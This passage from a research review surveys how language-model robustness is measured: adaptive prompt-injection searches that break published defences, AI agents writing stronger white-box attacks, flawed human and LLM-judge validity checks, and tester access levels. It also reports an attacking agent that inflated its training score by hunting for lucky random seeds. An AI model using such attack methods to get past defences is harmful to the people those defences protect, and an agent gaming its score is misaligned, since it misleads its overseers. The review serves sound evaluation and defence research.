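In the first row, the static attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A designer who tested a new defence on this model with the static attack would have measured 0% even if the defence did nothing. A static test therefore needs an undefended baseline, and it can show an improvement only if the attack sometimes works on that baseline.

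The table also shows that some defences help. PIGuard reduced the search's success on Gemini from 100% to 71%, and the median number of queries before a success rose from 13 to 46. But it also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting hardly affected the search on Gemini but reduced its success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The results contradict the near-zero success rates that most of the designers had published, but not the weaker claim that a defence makes attacks harder.

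### Gradients, reinforcement learning and people

Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, largely because text is discrete, and generally recommend attacks that work on text directly. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites evidence that gradient-based methods are less effective on larger and more recent models.

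The re-tests provide little evidence for or against this view, because Nasr and colleagues used gradients on only one of the 12 defences. On that defence, RPO, the gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The experiments show that an attacker can break all 12 without gradients, but gradients might also have worked on the other 11.

People did better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and compared contestants with the search on 29 cases that both had attempted. In each case at least one contestant succeeded, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because many contestants worked on each case and the search ran only once. Three contestants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

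By late 2026, defenders may have gained the advantage. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fail less than 1% of the time on attacks that people wrote for an earlier public contest. Because these attacks were transferred from that contest, the low rate is weak evidence of how well the models would resist new attempts by the same people. Kurakin and colleagues' own attack, in which a group of AI agents shares notes while searching, still succeeded against models that had done well on public tests.

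### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Meta-SecAlign has become a common target for new attacks because it resisted earlier ones well. It is an open model built on Llama 3 and trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The training inserts an instruction from one example at a random position in the data of another, and the model learns to prefer the answer to the real instruction (*Meta-SecAlign*, 2025). The insertions come from a set of known attack types, not from a search for the attacks that work best on the current model. Nasr and colleagues argue that image research had already shown the weakness of this approach, since adversarial training on images gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for harmful inputs throughout training.

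In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to develop better white-box attacks. An agent starts with 33 published methods and their results. It writes a new algorithm, runs it, studies the outcome and tries again, often for about 100 rounds. The agents developed their algorithms on a neutral task, which was to make other models output random sequences of ten tokens. The researchers then attacked Meta-SecAlign with these algorithms without adapting them to it.

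The test used 50 instructions that the agents had not seen. An attack could add 20 tokens to the untrusted text, and it succeeded if the model output a particular word instead of doing what the user asked. All methods had the same compute budget. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the best algorithms from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time, and the best from GPT-5.5 succeeded 92% of the time. The best earlier method reached 82% after automated tuning of its settings. The first version of the paper gave the best earlier method's success rate as 56%, so the margin more than halved in the revision.

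The remaining 18-point improvement came from the search algorithm, since the tuned methods also used gradients and had the same compute. The agents mostly recombined published ideas, and Claude and Kimi independently combined the same two earlier methods, with different settings.

Two details of the test limit how far the 100% result applies. The attack worked directly on tokens, and Panfilov and colleagues note that some of the sequences might turn into different tokens if typed as text, so an outsider who can submit only text might succeed less often. They also ran the large model with its weights stored at lower precision, and the full-precision model could behave slightly differently.

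In a separate run, an agent attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that decides whether a message is safe. Four existing methods succeeded on at most 10% of 40 unseen requests, while the agent's algorithm succeeded on up to 40%. Later in the same run, the agent began to improve its training score by illegitimate means, such as looking for lucky random seeds. These changes did not help on unseen requests, so automated attack research needs separate test cases, as other machine-learning research does.

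*Claudini* also compares methods with and without gradients at equal compute, which most earlier experiments did not do. The task was again to produce random ten-token sequences. The table shows the average loss across five models for some of the methods. A lower loss means the model was closer to producing the sequence.

| Method | Uses gradients? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithms from Claude | yes | 1.85 |
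| Best earlier method, tuned | yes | 2.51 |
| GCG | yes | 4.43 |
| ARCA | yes | 7.11 |
| LLS, a genetic algorithm | no | 10.51 |
| GBDA | yes | 11.01 |
| PRS, a random search | no | 12.33 |

PRS makes random changes and keeps those that lower the loss, which is close to the control missing from the experiments on GCG described earlier. GCG did far better with the same compute, so the gradient contributed a great deal on this task. The task suits gradients, however, because the attack could use any token in the vocabulary and did not have to produce readable text. Panfilov and colleagues had also removed the hand-written prompts that make PRS effective as a jailbreak, and they caution that a method that does poorly here is not necessarily weak elsewhere.

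### Gradient access, adaptation or compute?

The reversals in this section have different causes. For the overconfident classifiers, the cause was a simple adaptation of the attacks. Raina and colleagues ran the same four attacks again and changed only the temperature of the model they searched on. They did not need gradients with respect to the text or a longer search.

The search used by Nasr and colleagues made many more attempts than the static attack, learned from the responses, used a capable language model to write new texts and could take account of the defence. One experiment isolates the effect of this last difference. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about the defence and 95% when given its full design. Most of the successes therefore did not depend on knowledge of the defence.

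GPT-5 Mini's results lead to the same conclusion. It had no defence to adapt to, so the rise from 0% to 75% required only repeated attempts and feedback from the model. Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* in which an attacking model receives each response and revises its approach. When they counted only the first attempt in each of 21 scenarios, success was between 0% and 1%. The attacking models were the same as in the full test, so a single-attempt test can make a capable attacker look harmless.

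A robustness figure from an adaptive test depends on the query limit and the attacking model. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON on GPT-5 Mini, it needed a median of 110 queries, so a limit of 100 would have missed at least half of those successes. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, every target became less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack, so robustness figures may get worse as better attackers become available.

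Adaptive attacks can still be weak. Kurakin and colleagues found that Siren, which they describe as the only adaptive attacker of its kind reproducible from open code, rarely succeeded even on an older generation of models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between static and adaptive success rates than Nasr and colleagues found. On Qwen3-4B, the highest success rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Static attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The models and attacks differed from those in the earlier re-test, so the lower figures don't show that the defences had improved.

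None of these reversals required gradient access. It helped greatly at equal compute in *Claudini*'s experiments on random sequences. But the re-tests of the 12 defences don't show how much it would have added, since only one re-test included a gradient-based attack.

### How defence researchers have responded

The designers of the 12 defences do not seem to have published replies to Nasr and colleagues, but other defence researchers have addressed the criticism. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a way of training agents to resist prompt injection, claims robustness only to static attacks. The researchers argue that an adaptive attack tests a different question, because it gives the attacker an extra ability. They tried one adaptive black-box attack, which learns from a reward it receives when it succeeds. For most of the models and defences, the reward stayed at zero throughout, so the attack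 had nothing to learn from. Other researchers might have reported these runs as a success rate of zero, but *RAISED* leaves them out of its evidence because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) accepts that adaptive attacks defeat single defences. It cites an earlier re-test by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences they tried. It therefore combines detectors that rely on unrelated signals, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. This is reasonable, but Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several guardrails. They do consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

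Another approach is to stop relying on a model for protection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive black-box attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that depended on the model protecting itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it and let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Those failed attacks do not prove that the filter is secure, but a programmer can read its code and work out which outputs it will block. The filter stops only leaks that match its rules, and it would not prevent an agent from taking a harmful action before replying.

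## Human checks of whether attacks are valid

A weak attack misses errors and makes a model look more robust than it is. A test can also count errors that don't exist. Attacks on text usually change words, and a changed word can change the correct answer. If the model then gives the new correct answer, the test still counts a failure. No automatic measure can reliably detect this, so researchers have asked people to check whether the correct answer has changed.

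### Marked wrong for being right

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A critic wrote that the makers of a film "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", and BERT correctly classified this as positive. TextFooler, the greedy synonym attack, changed the words to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's classification changed to negative.

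The attack counts as a success because BERT's answer changed from the original label, "positive", to "negative". But replacing "riveting" with "baffling" turns praise into criticism, and most readers would probably call the new sentence negative too. The test therefore marks BERT wrong for responding to a change in meaning, and it would have passed a model that still answered "positive".

Another example from the same paper shows a real error. "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" is a negative comment, and it stays negative if "film" becomes "films", but that change made BERT classify it as positive.

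### Does the new text mean the same?

The designers of the best-known attacks tested their altered texts on people. Alzantot and colleagues reported that people classified the texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Jin and colleagues reported much the same for TextFooler. Morris and colleagues suspected that the questions in such studies were too easy, because people tend to call two passages similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

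They therefore showed people both versions with the differences highlighted and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). For each combination of attack and dataset, they collected ten answers on each of 100 successful texts. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both well below 4 ("Agree"). On average, only about five of the ten people chose the most popular answer for a text.

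A grammar checker also found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. People shown a mix of real and altered film-review sentences correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's rules stricter. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, levels at which people generally agreed that the meaning was the same. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows the results for BERT.

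| Dataset | Meaning score, original rules | Meaning score, strict rules | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Strict rules remove good substitutes along with bad ones, so the lower success rates don't mean that only about one success in eight was valid. Berger and colleagues found that at a similarity of 0.9, the attack often has no substitutes to try. The lower rates apply to a much smaller set of perturbations, within which BERT is fairly robust to this attack.

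Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, also point out that people accepted some substitutes well below the 0.9 threshold. Their own study covered four attacks on BERT models that classified news stories and Yelp reviews. For each attack, people saw 100 single-word swaps, each in an 11-word window, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. A rating of 5 meant "Somewhat Agree".

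| Attack | Average score | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE scored lowest even though its limit on sentence similarity was the strictest of the four. Like BERT-Attack, it takes its substitutes from a language model, whose suggestions fit the sentence but may not keep its meaning. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.5, BERT-Attack's success rate on news stories fell from 79.4% to 20.7% and BAE's fell from 14.3% to 0.3%.

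Their best-known result is that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Nobody rated whole texts to obtain this figure. Hauser and colleagues treated a text as valid only if every swap in it was valid, and estimated the share of valid texts as

$$\sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful texts with $i$ swaps and $q$ is the share of swaps that people accepted. For TextFooler, $q$ is about 0.24, so a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, a text with two has about 6%, and a text with three has about 1%.

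The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they are not, but argue that the true share of valid texts is probably even lower, since people are less likely to accept several changes at once. A more serious objection is that the standard is stricter than the definition of an adversarial example, which requires only that the right answer stay the same. Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" ruins the meaning of a film review but doesn't make it less favourable. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), Chiang and Lee also question whether the substitutes are really synonyms.

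### Does the new text have the same answer?

Other studies avoid this objection by asking people to do the model's task. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five standard language tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two questions are duplicates. To build a static test set with reliable labels, they had five people label each generated text. At least four of the five agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the texts.

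A four-out-of-five rule also rejects some unaltered texts, but this explains little of the result. If each person were right 87% of the time, independently of the others, about 87% of unaltered texts would pass.

Wang and colleagues may have made the figure worse by keeping only texts that fooled all three of the models they used to build the attacks. This filter probably favours invalid texts, for the same reason that the review of meaning in *DecisionRobust* removed more of the successes after transfer.

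Models still made many errors on the texts that passed a careful human check. One large model, ELECTRA, averaged 93.16 on the original benchmark and 41.69 on the new one. The second score doesn't estimate performance on typical text, because Wang and colleagues selected the attack texts for fooling similar models, and the new test set also contains examples that people wrote.

The results for misspellings are much more favourable. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip's character edits by asking people to classify 600 news stories by topic, with at least three people classifying each story. Half the stories had been altered, and a classifier that was right about all 300 of these before the edits was wrong about all of them afterwards. People's median accuracy fell by only 1.78 percentage points, from 87.49% on the unaltered stories to 85.71% on the altered ones.

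Two features of the test help explain the difference from the other studies. HotFlip rejected any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, so readers saw "mooP" instead of "mood" and could guess what the writer meant. A single altered word also mattered less in this task, because a news story usually contains many clues to its topic, whereas the sentiment of a short review may depend on one adjective. The study doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

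### Gradients, fluency and meaning

HotFlip is a gradient-based attack, and TextFooler and BAE are black-box attacks, but the attacks also made different kinds of edit, so these results don't show that gradients preserve meaning better. Hou and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because both of the attacks they tested replaced words with candidates from a language model. They argue that black-box attacks often produce ambiguous or invalid texts, a problem that TextGrad's fluency term was meant to reduce.

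In what they call a preliminary evaluation, Hou and colleagues picked 100 film-review sentences on which two attacks, TextGrad and BAE, had both succeeded, giving 200 altered sentences. Four people labelled each altered sentence positive or negative without seeing the original label. On average, their answers matched the original label for 43.5% of TextGrad's sentences and 39.75% of BAE's. With 400 answers per attack, the difference is 15 answers, too few to show that either attack is better.

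Both figures are below the 50% that random answers would produce. There were only two labels, so anyone who disagreed with the original label agreed with the model that the attack had supposedly fooled. For both attacks, people agreed with the model more often than with the original label.

BAE's figure of almost 40% is far higher than the one from Hauser and colleagues, who estimated that only about 1% of BAE's texts were valid. The datasets and the attack's settings differed, but part of the gap must come from the standard used, because the first figure depends on whether the label survives and the second on whether every swap preserves the meaning.

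In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) adjusted three attacks so that each lowered a classifier's accuracy on short Yelp reviews to about the same levels. People then judged 50 texts per attack at each level on whether the new text was a good paraphrase, how natural it sounded, and whether it was positive or negative. TextFooler was generally the best of the three, and HotFlip's word-swapping version, which uses gradients, was comparable overall. The third attack, which moves embeddings by gradient and maps them back to words, did worse on paraphrasing and fluency. For all three, raising the success rate meant that the new texts kept less of the original sentiment.

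On an automatic measure of meaning, TextFooler scored 84.1 out of 100 and HotFlip 38.1 when both had lowered accuracy to about 75%. TextFooler has an advantage on this measure because it uses the same kind of sentence-similarity score to reject substitutes. It also takes its substitutes from embeddings adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms, while HotFlip used ordinary embeddings. A gradient attack like HotFlip could use both safeguards.

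Fluency constraints remove clumsy or ungrammatical sentences, but "a baffling film" is as fluent as "a riveting film". An attack constrained only by fluency can therefore still swap in a word that reverses the sentiment, and a stronger optimiser may do this more often.

### When another model decides

In tests of chatbots, another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, and it can wrongly label a failed attack as successful.

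*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five attacks, using requests from a set of 100. People rated each reply from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance. The researchers counted 3 or more as harmful and ignored whether harmful instructions would work, so a stricter definition would have left even fewer genuine successes.

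They then tested four widely used judges on a selection of these replies, half of which people had labeled harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. One judge scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% on the larger Gemma model's replies to such requests. Changing the score at which a judge called a reply harmful did not solve the problem. Agreement among judges did not guarantee a correct answer either, because they sometimes all made the same mistake.

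These results apply to difficult cases because, to save effort, people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most obvious refusals, which judges presumably classify well, so accuracy across all replies should be higher. But success rates are calculated from the replies that a judge flags, so errors on these difficult cases still affect them.

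Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to benefit from a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ independent replies is

$$1 - (1-f)^N$$

If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies as harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.1% for one reply, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. In a study by Schwinn and colleagues, the Best-of-N attack, which samples replies to many randomly misspelled versions of a request, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

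Their correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. This can overcorrect when a request has several flagged replies. If 20% of flagged replies are harmful and a request has five, the chance that at least one is harmful is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, not 20%. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues use this second calculation in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), which introduces a new black-box attack. The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake on every reply to a request, five flagged replies are no better evidence than one.

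Limbach and colleagues also found that judges can overstate success by up to 213%, though this figure is not typical. It comes from testing an earlier attack called Inpainting against the defence Circuit Breakers. The judge's labels gave a success rate of 36.7%. One of the researchers then read all 65 flagged replies without knowing which attack or defence had produced them, and the success rate fell to 11.7%. The check needed no statistical correction because it covered every flagged reply, but it relied on one person's judgement.

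Attacks on models that use Circuit Breakers may be unusually hard to judge, because this defense makes a model produce incoherent text when a conversation turns harmful. Limbach and colleagues noticed that some judges rated this text as highly harmful. Another judge counted empty replies as successful attacks. The measured success rate also depends on the score cutoff for success. StrongREJECT scores replies from 0 to 1, and Best-of-N's success rate against one Qwen2.5 model fell from 100% to 45% when the cutoff rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

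Neither study labelled the replies that StrongREJECT rated harmless, so they don't show how many successful attacks it missed. Schwinn and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attacks on the judges made them label every harmful output as safe. A judge's mistakes can therefore make a model look either more or less robust than it is.

### Two errors in opposite directions

When a test counts invalid texts as failures, accuracy under attack is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy. Even checking every allowed text gives too low a figure if some of those texts have a different right answer. Let $R$ be the share of inputs on which the model is right for every allowed text that keeps the original answer. Let $M$ be the share for which a genuine error exists but the attack reports none, and $F$ the share for which no genuine error exists but the attack reports one. Then

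$$\text{accuracy under attack} = R + M - F$$

A weak search increases $M$ and makes the model look better. Invalid texts increase $F$ and make it look worse. The two would cancel only if $M$ and $F$ happened to be equal, and nothing in the design of a test makes them equal. Suppose a tester runs the same attack on two models:

| Model | $R$ | $M$ | $F$ | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
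| A | 50% | 20% | 5% | 65% |
| B | 60% | 5% | 20% | 45% |

Model B is more robust, but its test result is 20 points lower. This could happen if model A's scores are so extreme that the search misses attacks that would work, as in the experiments by Raina and colleagues, while model B is better at changing its answer when a substitute changes the meaning. The test can count each of these correct changes as a failure.

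Improving the search doesn't remove the bias. If the rules allow invalid texts, a stronger attack finds more of them as well as more genuine errors, so $M$ falls and $F$ rises. Extra attempts on a chatbot have the same effect, because each one is another chance for the attack to succeed and for the judge to make a mistake. Stricter rules reduce $F$, but the test then covers fewer of the ways people might reword a text.

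Removing invalid texts after the attack has finished is only a partial remedy. Hou and colleagues' BERT model scored 93.1% on unaltered film-review sentences and 6.0% under TextGrad. In their human evaluation, the original label still held for only 43.5% of the successful texts. If that rate applied to all the successful texts, counting only the valid ones as failures would raise accuracy to about 55%. This estimate is rough, because the evaluators saw only sentences that BAE had also attacked successfully. It also probably overstates robustness. TextGrad keeps the most fluent of the successful texts it has sampled, without checking whether the original label still holds, so it may have discarded a valid text in favour of an invalid one. If the invalid text is then removed, the model is counted as correct on that sentence even though a valid attack was found, unless the attack resumes its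 search.

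## What access evaluators have, and the case for each kind of test

A tester's access determines which attacks they can run. Anyone can download Llama 3, Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2, compute gradients and change the weights. The developer of a closed model decides what outsiders may see, and most outsiders see only the model's replies. Some researchers argue that tests without internal access can't show how badly a model might behave. Others want a standard black-box attack because it could be run on every system.

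### What outside testers may see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed evaluation reports from AI companies and outside testers. Testers often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and usually had days rather than weeks to work. In 2025, Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety lab, no more than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In such a short time, testers can rarely design new methods, adapt existing ones or repeat failed tests, so they are likely to run ready-made attacks rather than adaptive ones.

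Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to a model. The last column of the table adds attacks that each level makes possible.

| Access | What the tester can see or do | Examples of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read replies; possibly switch off filters or use a version without safety training | Label-only attacks, PAIR |
| Grey-box | Also see token probabilities and some internal activity, and fine-tune the model on chosen data | TextFooler, PWWS |
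| White-box | Also see gradients and all internal activity, and inspect the filters directly | HotFlip, TextGrad, GCG |

Robustness researchers usually call TextFooler a black-box attack, but it needs the model's scores, which is grey-box access under this scheme. A tester with "black-box access" to a closed model may therefore be unable to run most of the standard black-box attacks on text.

Testers who can't see a model's probabilities can estimate them by repeated sampling, but this takes many more queries. Suppose a model answers "positive" 80% of the time, and swapping in a synonym lowers this to 79%. A tester who can see the probabilities needs only one query for each version of the text to detect the drop. A tester who can only count answers needs about 13,000 replies to each version before the expected drop is twice its standard error.

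Even ordinary customer access can end without warning. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach and colleagues report that OpenAI suspended their account during early experiments, even though the company had granted them research access for this kind of testing. They decided not to attack Anthropic's models for similar reasons.

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Charnock and colleagues note that some developers report results only with safeguards switched on, which can make a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. A low attack success rate in such a report could come from the model or from a filter around it. Readers also need to know whether the attacker could adapt to the replies and how many attempts it had, since both made a large difference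 in the re-tests by Nasr and colleagues.

### Official guidance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the most specific official guidance on access. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be five to 15 such companies.

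The code, as given on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, commits these companies to testing their safeguards against adversarial attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. They must give testers "adequate access", which includes internal activity, gradients and raw scores "as appropriate", along with the model version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Companies must also give independent outside testers adequate access and time, unless the new model is at least as safe as an existing one or they can't find anyone qualified.

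The phrase "as appropriate" leaves room for argument about when a tester needs gradients. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large gains in capability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the results. This is their interpretation, and a company could defend a narrower one.

The code also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. If none of those people can obtain the weights, a test without gradients might meet this standard and still be far from the model's worst case.

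The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attackers by what they know but does not prescribe what access evaluators should have. It treats white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against worst-case attackers, and calls black-box attacks "the most practical" because they use the interface that ordinary users have. NIST warns that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could find. It also advises researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

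NIST lists limiting the number of queries and withholding token probabilities among possible protections. Both can hinder an attacker, but if an evaluator has to work under the same limits, an attack may fail because of those limits rather than because the model is robust.

### The case for white-box tests

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should have white-box access even to systems that the public will use only through an interface. One reason is that access may change after the test. Weights can leak, as those of the image generator Stable Diffusion did, or a developer may release them, as Meta did with Llama 2. A developer may also let customers fine-tune a closed model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. Researchers found that fine-tuning that model on as few as ten examples could remove its safeguards. Attackers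 also use open models to build transfer attacks on closed ones, so withholding a model's weights gives only partial protection.

Casper and colleagues also argue that white-box attacks are stronger and more efficient. Their clearest evidence comes from images, where many black-box attacks are indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. They concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that people write some of the most effective prompts. But they expect gradient searches to find different failures, such as those caused by strings of odd tokens that no person would think to try. On this view, a tester should use both kinds of attack, which requires white-box access.

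Internal access may also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. Sample conversations can reveal this behaviour but can't rule it out. If classifiers couldn't predict from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the auditor would have better evidence that the answers don't depend on it. This evidence would still be imperfect, because a better classifier might succeed.

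In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what internal access adds. They followed the engineering principle that a building should withstand several times the load it will carry, so their "tampering" attacks change a model's weights or internal activity, which a user who only types text can't do.

In the main experiment, Che and colleagues trained 64 versions of Llama 3 8B to forget biology knowledge with dangerous uses, and added a 65th released by other researchers. They then tried to recover this knowledge with five text attacks, including GCG, BEAST and PAIR, and six tampering attacks. The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and the best version from each of four forgetting methods. Random guessing would score about 25%.

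| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting seemed to remove almost all the knowledge when tested only with text attacks, but tampering restored nearly all of the original score. TAR resisted tampering much better, but it also damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

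Most of the gain from the strongest tampering attacks probably came from knowledge still in the model's weights. These attacks fine-tuned the model on biology papers, which could in principle have taught it new facts, but they involved little training. No fine-tuning attack used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps, and with six of the eight forgetting methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

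Anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights, so for such a model these results measure a real threat. Yet according to Che and colleagues, the safety tests that Meta reported running before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include such attacks.

### When no text can produce the failure

The case is harder to make for a model whose weights are secret. Users can send it only text, and text may be unable to produce the internal state that causes a failure. Attacks on embeddings have the same problem.

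Suppose $R_{\text{text}}$ is the model's robust accuracy over the permitted texts, and $R_{\text{int}}$ is its robust accuracy over a set of internal changes large enough to reproduce the effect of every one of those texts. A larger set can only contain more errors, so

$$R_{\text{int}} \le R_{\text{text}}$$

A proof that the model withstands all the internal changes would therefore cover the texts too. This is why interval bounds can certify a text classifier even though their boxes contain points that are not words. But an attack on internal states doesn't measure $R_{\text{int}}$. It gives an accuracy under attack, $A_{\text{int}}$, which is only an upper bound:

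$$R_{\text{int}} \le A_{\text{int}}$$

These two inequalities don't determine whether $A_{\text{int}}$ is above or below $R_{\text{text}}$. If $R_{\text{int}}$ is 20% and $R_{\text{text}}$ is 50%, a strong internal attack might give an $A_{\text{int}}$ of 25%, which makes the model look less robust to text attacks than it is, while a weak one might give 60%, which makes it look more robust. For fine-tuning attacks, even the first inequality need not hold, because changing the weights is a different operation from changing the text.

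Che and colleagues found that on 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five text attacks. They then tried private text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 models. They conclude that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what an unknown text attack might achieve.

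But a cautious estimate may not be informative. An attack that restored all the knowledge in every model would do at least as well as the text attacks on all 65 models, but it couldn't show which models were safer. It matters more whether models that resist tampering also resist text attacks. Che and colleagues found that resistance to text attacks correlated with resistance to attacks on embeddings and other internal activity, to the removal of some weights, and to fine-tuning on harmless text. Fine-tuning on biology papers, which gave the cautious estimates, followed a different pattern from all the other attacks. In a statistical model that used four attacks to predict the result of the worst text attack, adding tampering results raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is modest, and all 65 models descend from Llama 3 8B, many as successive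 versions from the same training run.

When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with jailbreaks on nine models, they found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of the five text attacks. Tampering results did correlate with those of Cascade, a private attack that works over several turns of conversation. Nine models are too few for either finding to be conclusive.

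Two precedents suggest that internal failures should be taken seriously, because weaknesses that seemed beyond the reach of text attacks proved to be within it. In 2023, Vicuna resisted most text attacks but not attacks through images, and GCG later succeeded with text alone. Representation rerouting is also the technique behind Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence that later text attacks broke. Both cases involved refusing harmful requests, however, which is a different task from forgetting biology.

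NIST cites a more general theoretical result that if a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. This makes it more likely that a failure has some corresponding text. But an attacker might not be able to find that prompt, and the rules of a particular test might not allow it.

### The case for black-box tests

Limbach and colleagues start with the systems people use. The most capable and widely used models are closed, so outside researchers can't run gradient attacks on them. Companies also add filters that check prompts and replies. A model's reply consists of discrete tokens, so an attack can't follow a gradient from the filter's decision back through the reply to the prompt. A black-box attack can treat the model and its filters as one system, and the same procedure works on any such system.

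*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit because the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, when it told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

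Limbach and colleagues want to follow the example of AutoAttack, which gave image researchers a common test. They want an attack on chatbots that adapts to the target without manual work, improves with more computation and aims for replies that are actually harmful. Their attack trains a language model to write prompts that earn higher harmfulness scores from a judge, with access only to the target's replies.

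They compared it with several other attacks, allowing each 512 replies per request. The table shows success rates on the 60 requests they used for training. Jailbreak-R1 is an earlier black-box attack that also trains a language model.

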